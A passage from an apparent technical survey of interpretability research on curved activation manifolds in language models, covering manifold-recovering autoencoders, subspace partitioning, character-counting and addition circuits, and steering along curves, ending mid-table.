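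The last term penalizes the information each latent carries. A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it is pure noise. A latent with σ_j = 0.01 carries a precise value and adds a penalty of at least 4.1. Training therefore makes a latent precise only if doing so improves the reconstruction enough. But noise from unused latents still reaches the decoder, which can usually block it only by setting their weights to zero. This makes those latents unavailable for every input, so an ordinary VAE tends to use the same latents for all inputs.

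VAEase removes this problem by giving the decoder

z̃_j = (1 − σ_j) z_j

The decoder receives exactly zero when σ_j is 1 and almost exactly μ_j when σ_j is close to 0, so the encoder can switch a latent off for one activation and on for the next.

Lu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the number of active latents equals the intrinsic dimension. Suppose that each data point lies on one of several manifolds with dimensions r₁, r₂, …, and that the autoencoder has at least r₁ + r₂ + … latents. As γ approaches zero, the best possible solution reconstructs the data perfectly and uses exactly r_i latents at almost every point of manifold i. With fewer active latents, some reconstruction error would remain, and the loss would grow without bound because it divides this error by γ. Each extra latent would add about ½ log(1/γ) to the loss without reducing the error.

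The theorem requires that each manifold can be flattened smoothly onto a space of its own dimension. This holds for an open curve, such as the one Modell fitted to release dates, but not for a closed circle, because a single coordinate running around the circle has to jump somewhere. The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not reach. For a very simplified model with one data point, Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase has a single minimum, up to changes of sign, while a comparable SAE can have 2^d minima.

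On synthetic data, the number of latents VAEase used was close to the true dimension. For three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents. A TopK SAE limited to four active latents per point used 10, 10 and 7 in total, because it used different latents in different parts of the same subspace. For four curved manifolds with dimensions of 5, 5, 10 and 10, VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents, while the SAEs used between 10 and 39.

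### VAEase on language-model activations

The team also trained each method on about 2.1 million activations, with 512 dimensions each, from a model in the Pythia family.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of coefficients | 46.2 | 38.2 |
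| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents, so it did best however one weighs accuracy against sparsity. But this experiment does not test manifold recovery, because the decoder was linear. Each latent again corresponded to a single direction, so the number of active latents no longer measures intrinsic dimension. A one-dimensional curve that bends through five dimensions could need five latents. The autoencoders also had only 300 latents, far fewer than a typical SAE for interpretability. Lu and colleagues say that explaining the language model was outside their scope, and they did not examine what the latents represent. The obvious next experiment, which has not yet been done, is to train an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder on language-model activations with known manifolds.

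### Dividing the space by neighbour distance

Neighbour distance minimization (NDM), from Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divides up the dimensions of activation space. It learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and cuts the new coordinates into groups. Each group is a subspace perpendicular to all the others. Training adjusts R to minimise

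Σ (average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within subspace s), summed over all subspaces s

Two circles of radius one in perpendicular planes show why this works. Suppose there are 10,000 activations, each the sum of a random point from each circle. If the subspaces match the two planes, the points in each subspace lie on a circle, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.0003. If each subspace instead takes one axis from each plane, the points spread over a square, and the average distance rises to about 0.009. The correct division therefore makes the loss about 30 times smaller.

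Huang and Hahn make the slightly different assumption that features come in groups, with at most one feature per group active at a time. For example, the previous word can be "the" or "under" but not both. They also connect the loss to statistical independence. Short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy, a measure of how spread out the data are. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the individual subspaces reduces the dependence between them. The argument is heuristic because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance and the loss does not.

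The method also determines the number and size of the subspaces from the data. For GPT-2 small, training starts with subspaces of 32 dimensions. The method periodically estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much information one subspace carries about the other. It merges pairs above a threshold and repeats this until no pair exceeds it.

### Tests against known circuits

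A circuit is a set of model components that carry out a task together. Earlier researchers had worked out two circuits in GPT-2 small in detail, so Huang and Hahn knew which information should be present at certain layers. One circuit completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They ran the same prompt with 1701 as the starting year, then copied the coordinates of one subspace from that run into the original run. Copying the coordinates of one 64-dimensional subspace of layer 9 reduced the total probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points. The next most effective subspace reduced it by only 5.4.

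They ran five tests of this kind and measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all of it. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE atoms, adapted from the method of Engels and colleagues, and 0.21 to 0.38 for simpler baselines such as PCA. Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings on the same five tests, which favours it, but 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored above 0.56. Results varied by task, and for the name of a sentence's subject, the SAE clusters concentrated the raw effect more than NDM did (0.74 against 0.50).

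To interpret a subspace, they took an activation and looked for other tokens with similar coordinates in that subspace. In layer 4, separate subspaces held the current token, its position in the text, the previous token, and the topic. Two of the 11 subspaces had no clear meaning. A curve could plausibly represent position in the text, but they did not examine the shape of the points in that subspace.

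Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B prompts that contradict what the models know, such as a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Qwen repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Patching in the activations of one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored knowledge, raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace had no effect in the test that disrupted the model's copying from the prompt. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only that copying. This is good evidence that the partition separates parts of the model's computation, though Huang and Hahn caution that the circuits behind these answers are unknown.

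### What an orthogonal partition cannot hold

A partition into perpendicular subspaces cannot represent superposition between them. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, enough for 384 perpendicular planes or 24 perpendicular subspaces of 32 dimensions. If the model represents more than 384 circles, some of their planes have to overlap, and no rotation can give each circle its own subspace. A block-sparse featurizer does not have this limit because its blocks can overlap.

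The method allows for superposition inside a subspace, since features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference. It works less well when the subspaces themselves overlap, as they did in some of Huang and Hahn's toy networks. With four groups of features and 12 dimensions, a network kept the groups roughly perpendicular and left 6.6% of the variance unexplained. With ten dimensions, it superposed two of the groups, and the unexplained share rose to 16.6%. Overlap also increased when groups were rarely active, as in a two-group network where each group was absent 75% of the time.

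NDM is therefore better suited to the few kinds of information that nearly every token carries, such as position and topic, than to the many concepts that appear occasionally. Its subspaces are also large. The weekday circle would share a subspace of at least 32 dimensions with other information, and finding the circle within that subspace would take another method.

### Assumptions and evidence compared

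The additive mixture of manifolds causes a different problem for each autoencoder. If an activation is p + q, the products of its coordinates include products of p's coordinates with q's, which belong to neither concept. For four circles in perpendicular planes, 24 of the 36 distinct products mix two circles, and a bilinear autoencoder has to reconstruct these as well. The theorem for VAEase assumes that each point lies on a single manifold, so every combination of concepts would have to be treated separately, as with the mixture of factor analyzers. For 50 curves with four active at a time, the theorem would require 921,200 latents. A decoder could add the contributions of just 50 latents, but the theorem does not cover that solution.

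| Method | Main assumption | Output | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear autoencoder | Products of coordinates reveal the structure | Quadratic latents and the subspaces of their composites | Plots for Qwen3-0.6B |
| VAEase | Each activation lies on one manifold (for the theorem) | A code with a varying number of active latents | Error and sparsity on a Pythia model |
| NDM | Independent kinds of information occupy perpendicular subspaces | A partition of the whole space | Interventions in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B |

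There is no such evidence yet for Riemannian ICA, which Cunningham (2026) introduced in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*. At a given point, the method uses a probability density and a measure of distance to find directions along which the data vary independently, to a second-order approximation. Its source-recovery tests use synthetic data on known shapes, and Cunningham thinks it requires too much computation for typical pretrained models.

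NDM has the strongest evidence that a model uses what the method finds, but it has not isolated an individual manifold. Of these methods, only bilinear autoencoders have produced curved shapes when applied to language models, and no one has tested whether the models use those shapes.

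## What recovered manifolds reveal about a model's computation

Recovering a manifold shows how a model represents a concept, but not how the model uses that representation. In a few cases, researchers have also traced the computation. The most detailed examples are a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break a line of text, and several studies of how mid-sized models add numbers.

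### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to count characters, although its input is a list of tokens without their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 50 characters. The last line ends with "also called" and has reached 42 characters, which leaves eight. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the current count, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

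The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged Haiku's layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three principal components. Six components captured 95% of the variance, so the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and a span dimension of about six. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

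Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, while 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbours apart with vectors of similar length. It also creates some interference, in which the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls as the counts get further apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. They reproduced this pattern by starting with vectors that were similar only to their neighbours and compressing them into five dimensions.

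Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, build the curve together. Each of the main heads in the first layer contributes a vector along roughly one direction, and only their sum is curved. A head estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

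To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the team removed the curve's subspace from an early layer. This greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, they then replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Doing this in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

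### Rotating one curve against another

The width of the line has its own curve, at the newline tokens. To find out how close the line is to its end, the model has to compare the two curves, and certain attention heads do this with a rotation. A head gives each earlier token a score, and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. If c is the vector for the count at the current token and w is the vector for the width at the last newline, the relevant part of the score is

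(Qc)·(Kw)

where Q and K are matrices that the head has learned.

A circle is enough to show the principle. Let each character correspond to an angle ω, so that a count of i lies at angle ωi and a width of k at ωk. Without any rotation, the dot product is cos(ω(k − i)), which is highest when the line is already full. If Q turns the count forward by ε characters, it becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

and is highest when ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the score peaks at 45 characters on a 50-character line and at 75 on an 80-character line, so one rotation works for every width. If counts and widths lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply two steadily rising numbers, and the score would have no such peak.

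Haiku's heads match this description closely. Before a head's matrices act, the vectors for a count and the equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. The curve's shape also matters, because a linear map can slide curves built from Fourier harmonics along themselves but cannot do this for most highly curved shapes. Fourier harmonics fit Haiku's curve nearly as well as principal components do.

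A single head cannot measure the remaining space accurately. For example, one head responds almost identically when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Haiku combines about three heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant distances.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. Their sum therefore preserves both numbers, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages distinguished line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

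Knowing which heads mattered also helped the team find inputs that cause errors. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker used in code diffs. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested left the newline as the top prediction. This result supports the account of the heads more than that of the curve.

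### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues first found the mechanism with a sparse dictionary of 10 million atoms. Ten atoms tile the count curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Two are usually active at once, and together the ten rebuild the curve with slight kinks. Dictionaries of different sizes gave similar ranges, so enlarging the dictionary did not keep dividing the manifold into finer pieces.

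Gurnee and colleagues regard atoms and curves as two valid descriptions of the same thing. Describing a head with atoms means listing how strongly each count atom interacts with each width atom, which would take 100 numbers per head if there were ten of each. With curves, the same behaviour is one rotation by a few characters. They call the added difficulty of the longer description a "complexity tax", because the atoms may describe the computation correctly but make it needlessly hard to understand. They did not measure this tax, and for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word, they had only the description by atoms.

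They describe their work as proof that such structures exist, but call for methods that find them without supervision. Automatic labels for atoms are unlikely to meet this need. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that these labels often miss an atom's role in counting.

The pattern carries over only partly to other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth, one component explained over 90% of the variance between averages. However, in the Gemma 2 2B layer they plotted, depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and depth 0 stood apart. This looks more like a detector for being inside brackets than a curve that tracks depth. The size of numbers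 needed four or five components and showed no clear order.

Some heads in Qwen3-4B strongly rearranged the distances between values for both indentation and number size, but preserved their order only for indentation. The measure covers only the query side of a head, so it cannot show whether the head compares two quantities as Haiku's heads do. Bassi and Tomar also measured how their interventions affected the accuracy of probes rather than the models' output.

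### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed linear map applied to

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term places the numbers along a line, and each pair of cosine and sine places them on a circle, where their positions repeat every T numbers. Together, these terms form a generalised helix, which spans at most eight dimensions because the sine for T = 2 is zero for every whole number.

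To test the fit in GPT-J, they changed the first number in a problem and then inserted the helix's approximation of the activation for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the helix does not fully account for how the model represents numbers.

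Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs, which are the parts of each layer that process each token separately, build the helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in later layers.

### Adding 7 and 5 by angles

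On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 lies at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it needs a way to combine them. Standard trigonometric identities would do it:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
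sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 7 are about (−0.309, −0.951) and those of 5 are (−1, 0). The identities give (0.309, 0.951), the point at 72 degrees.

The numbers 2, 12 and 22 share a point on this circle, so the model needs larger circles to distinguish them. On a circle of period 100, 12 lies at 43.2 degrees and 22 at 79.2 degrees. But 12 and 13 are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so a little noise could confuse them. The circle of period 2 separates them easily because it puts even and odd numbers on opposite sides. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the scheme as a set of smaller addition problems, one for each remainder, that the network solves in parallel.

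### A shared addition module

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The circles for months and weekdays suggest that a model might instead turn halfway round a circle of 12 months. The model's errors are also evidence against rotation. It is always right when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the answer runs past December, which should make no difference on a circle.

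The team used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that represents the starting month at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying this part of the activation from one question to another changed the answer accordingly in 93% of test cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 points, and the answer could now be copied. But a circle of answer months did not reliably appear at this token until layers 22 to 25.

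Copying between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the team copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Overall, it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced the sum, or the sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but produced different numbers when copied. The sum was often right even when the model's answer to the month question was wrong, as with "twenty months after October", where the model had computed 30. Many of its errors therefore come from converting the sum to a month, not from the addition.

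Probes for the circles, trained only on ordinary addition, could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. But steering required enlarging the circles to ten times their normal radius, and results varied between prompts. The directions can therefore influence the answer, but the need for such strong steering suggests that other factors may also contribute.

Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. The table shows accuracy in percent, with offsets of up to one full cycle for the calendar and clock tasks.

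| Task | Normal | Only these 28 neurons active in the MLP | These 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. A neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation h:

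output = SiLU(g·h)(u·h)d

where g and u are the directions it reads, d is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. In about 17 of the neurons, one reading mainly follows the starting hour, day or month and the other mainly follows the offset. Multiplying them is the kind of operation that the trigonometric identities require. The outputs of the neurons in a group then add up to a vector that points towards the sum on their circle.

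This is strong evidence for a shared addition mechanism in one model, but the numbering of weekdays is unclear. Copying sums between tasks worked best with Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday counted as 0.

### What the researchers knew beforehand

None of these discoveries came from fitting a direct method without labels. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions on Haiku and made little progress. They had not thought to separate the current count from the line width, did not expect the width to appear only at newlines, and looked for one-dimensional representations. They found the right quantities by looking at the atoms, which need no labels, but dozens of atoms seemed vaguely related to newlines until the team tested them on text with known line widths. They then used the known counts to obtain the curve.

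The arithmetic studies relied on labels throughout. Kantamneni and Tegmark ordered GPT-J's activations by number and looked for repeating patterns. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data, but they chose a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Feucht and colleagues specified the starting value, offset and answer before searching for each one's subspace, but they tried every period up to 150 for the circles. Goodfire says the team would not have discovered the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers this way.

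An unsupervised method could have helped most at the start of the line-break study, by showing that the count atoms belong to one curve. Numbers would probably be harder, because their circles lie in several nearly perpendicular planes. A block-sparse featurizer with small blocks might return each circle separately, and someone would still have to recognise that the circles represent the same number.

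### From shapes to operations

Decomposing activations into manifolds does not reveal which operation connects them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* compares manifolds to the data structures in a program and the network's computations to the operators that act on them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but inferring the model's algorithm from that circle would give the wrong one.

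Even the right circles can be compatible with more than one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark point to small networks that do modular addition with a "Pizza" algorithm instead of the clock. For 7 + 5, this algorithm can average the two numbers' points on the circle of period 10. The average lies in the direction of 216 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 432 degrees, which is again the position of 2. The algorithm uses the same circles for the inputs and the answer as the clock does, with different steps between them.

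Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in GPT-J that combines two helices into one. The multiplying neurons in Llama-3.1-8B partly explain how a model can do this, but Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model turns a sum into a month, which is where many of its mistakes arise. The line-break study leaves unclear how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

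In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how far the shapes alone account for behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to move its activations for starting months and offsets closer to ideal circles, without training it on any answers. Accuracy on month questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. A similar experiment with line breaks reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

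But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy on the month questions barely changed, at 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Training towards the ideal shape had evidently changed something else the model needed, outside the targeted circles.

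## Steering along a manifold

Steering usually adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, which pushes them off any curved manifold they lie on. Several studies from 2026 test whether steering along the manifold gives better control.

### Why a straight path can fail

The steering vector is often the difference h₁ − h₀, where h₀ is the average activation for the concept's current value and h₁ is the average for the desired one. Adding a growing fraction of this vector moves the activation along the chord, the straight line between the two averages. If the averages lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius one, the chord's midpoint is cos 60° = 0.5 from the centre, far from any activation the model normally produces. If they are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, where the angle is undefined.

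On a plain circle, the midpoint for 120 degrees still points towards the right intermediate value. A linear readout for that value returns half its usual score, so the model might become less certain without being wrong. Curves that bend through more dimensions are worse. Suppose the value θ has the activation

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

and the model scores each value by the dot product of the activation with that value's own point on the curve. At the point for 60 degrees, the score is 2 for 60 degrees and 0 for both 0 and 120 degrees. At the midpoint of the chord from 0 to 120 degrees, the score is 0 for 60 degrees and 0.5 for each end. The score for 60 degrees in fact stays at 0 along the whole chord, so the output jumps from one end to the other without visiting the middle.

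### Following the curve in Llama-3.1-8B

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked for such jumps in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages, and edited the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. Their method has three steps:

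1. Fit a smooth curve s(u) through the average activations for the correct answers, using the first 64 principal components. Here u is the position along the curve, which closes on itself for days and months and has two ends for letters and ages.
2. Choose a start u₀ and a target u₁, and compute s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁) at 50 values of t between 0 and 1.
3. Replace the 64 components of the activation with each of these points in turn, leave the rest of the activation alone, and let the model finish its computation.

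Linear steering uses (1 − t)h₀ + th₁ instead. It interpolates between activations, while manifold steering interpolates between positions on the curve.

To judge the results, the team asked how closely steered outputs resemble the model's normal ones. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for every possible answer and one for all other tokens. The team averaged the unsteered outputs for each correct answer, took the square root of every probability, and fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold. The distance between a steered output p and a point q on that curve is

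−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions. It is 1 when they are identical, which makes the distance 0. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the distance to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, added up over the 50 steps.

| Task | Distance, linear steering | Distance, manifold steering | Fit to the curve, chord | Fit to the curve, optimised path |
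|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Manifold steering kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal on average than linear steering did. It moved probability steadily from one answer to the next. Linear steering often jumped between distant answers, and near the middle of some paths an unrelated token became more likely than any answer. However, linear steering's deviation from normal outputs varies greatly between tasks. Dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap with normal outputs of 0.98 for linear steering on weekdays and 0.99 for manifold steering. For ages, the figures are 0.76 and 0.90. These averages understate the deviation near the middle of the path, but most outputs along the linear weekday path are close to normal.

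The comparison favours the curve in two ways. Linear steering replaced the whole activation, including everything specific to the prompt, while manifold steering changed only 64 components. The curve also passes exactly through the average activation for every answer. With 91 ages, a path of 50 steps is never far from one of these averages, so its outputs should look normal.

The last two columns of the table come from the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from the chord. They used R² to measure how closely the resulting path followed the curve fitted to the activations. In all four tasks the search moved towards this curve, though it had no information about the curve's shape. For months, letters and ages, a small penalty kept the path about as far from the origin as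 its endpoints, which discourages shortcuts through the middle. The weekday search recovered the curve just as well without this penalty, which makes it the study's best evidence that the curve matters.

The team also reports that distances along the two manifolds correlate at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.89. For letters and ages, a correlation near 1 is unsurprising because both distances grow with the number of steps between two values.

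Smooth transitions between days are compatible with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that the model treats the week as seven states. This close to the output, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday can split the probability between those two answers without representing a time between the two days.

### Surfaces and a video model

A concept with two coordinates needs a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted Llama with 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring points. The model learned from the prompt alone which words could follow which, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's position up or down the grid with little sideways movement. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints. The evidence that the two coordinates can be controlled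 independently is visual, as is the evidence from a similar test on a cylinder of 9 × 9 words.

The representation of weekdays can also have a second coordinate. When the team grouped Llama-3.1-70B's questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, each group formed its own ring, and the rings stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around the rings for larger numbers still moved the model's answers through the days in order, but with lower confidence. Position along the cylinder therefore seems to reflect the model's confidence.

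Outside language, the team trained a small network to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. They then moved the encoding of the car's position from near the bottom of the valley to a point high on the hill, close to the goal. When they moved it along the fitted curve, the decoded frames showed the car travelling smoothly. When they moved it along the chord, the car became blurred and then appeared at its destination. These frames are more convincing evidence than the correlation of 0.99 between the two manifolds, which was almost built in because the team defined the network's "behaviour" by how close an activation lay to points on the fitted curve.

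### Moving a belief about a mean

The concept in *The Shape of Beliefs* takes continuous values. The prompts are lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, Llama-3.2-1B predicts the next one with roughly the right mean and spread. The researchers took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to shift the model's belief to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100.

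Linear steering added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. This moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Steering along a spline fitted to the average activations for means between 300 and 700 shifted the mean as before and kept the width close to its original value.

However, the model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in a prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering off the curve can therefore produce a state that the model would also reach unsteered. The problem with linear steering is that it changed the model's confidence when the aim was to change only the mean.

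The spline was fitted to mean activations for values spaced 50 apart, including the target of 500. Steering to 500 is therefore close to copying in an activation that the model already produces for that value. A harder test would leave out the means around 500 and check whether the curve predicts the missing activation.

The researchers also tried steering with linear probes, each trained to recognise one mean. Steering along the fixed difference between the probes for 700 and 300 also widened the distribution. Using a direction that changed gradually from one probe to the next kept the width steady, but only for means from 300 to about 500. The study presents these comparisons as plots for one small model, so they are better evidence of what kind of error linear steering makes than of how large that error is.

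### Curveball steering

Traits such as power-seeking have no obvious scale from which to fit a curve. The method of Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, needs only two groups of examples, one with the trait and one without. It uses kernel PCA, which applies PCA after an implicit nonlinear transformation of the data. The kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

With p = 2, the transformed data include products of pairs of coordinates, like those that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct. A straight line in the transformed space can therefore be a curve in activation space. Steering takes four steps:

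1. Apply kernel PCA to the examples, and find the direction z from the average of one group to the average of the other.
2. Convert the current activation to kernel coordinates, and record the part of it that these coordinates fail to reconstruct.
3. Add αz, where α sets the strength.
4. Convert the result back to an activation, which is possible only approximately, and restore the part recorded in step 2.

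Under this method, two activations are close if their kernel coordinates are similar. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the same α can move different activations by different amounts and in different directions.

To justify steering along curves, Raval and colleagues tried to measure how curved activation space is. They trained variational autoencoders on the activations and divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their codes. They interpret ratios other than 1 as evidence of curvature. But the first distance is measured in activation space and the second in code space, so a decoder that doubled every code would give a ratio of 2 even if the space were flat. Variation in the ratio is more informative, although a decoder that stretches a flat space unevenly would also cause it.

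A test on artificial spheres is clearer because the team set the curvature. Curveball steering ended at least as close to the target group as the other method in 72.9% of settings, and its advantage was largest on the most curved spheres. On nearly flat spheres, the two methods performed about equally.

The results for two small language models are mixed. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four give the increase in a language model's scores for open-ended responses, on a scale of 100.

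| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
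| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons with fixed answers, but in only three of the eight with open-ended text. For rudeness, it did far worse in Llama but better in the other model, so the shape of the concept alone can't explain the results.

### Learning a distance from the outputs

Manifold steering requires knowing a concept's values and whether they form a line or a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) replaces this knowledge with a learned Riemannian metric, a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point of a space. Steering then means finding the shortest path between two activations. If the metric weights every direction equally everywhere, this path is the straight chord between them.

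Oozeer and colleagues want a step to be long if it changes the model's answer a lot. They measure the difference between two output distributions with the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2

They train an autoencoder so that the straight-line distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. Training requires a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days, but no label for any individual prompt. The path consists of 50 steps Δ, which an optimiser adjusts to minimise

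Σ √(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²)

where J describes how the code changes with the activation at that point, and the small number ε gives some length even to steps that do not affect the code.

This test of the method used the same four tasks and the same layer, with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The linear and spline methods changed only 64 principal components this time, while the learned method replaced all 4,096 dimensions. The first three columns of numbers show the distance from normal outputs, on a different scale from the earlier table. The last two show the probability of the target answer at the end of the path, and this probability was the same for linear and spline steering.

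| Task | Linear | Spline | Learned metric | Target, linear or spline | Target, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
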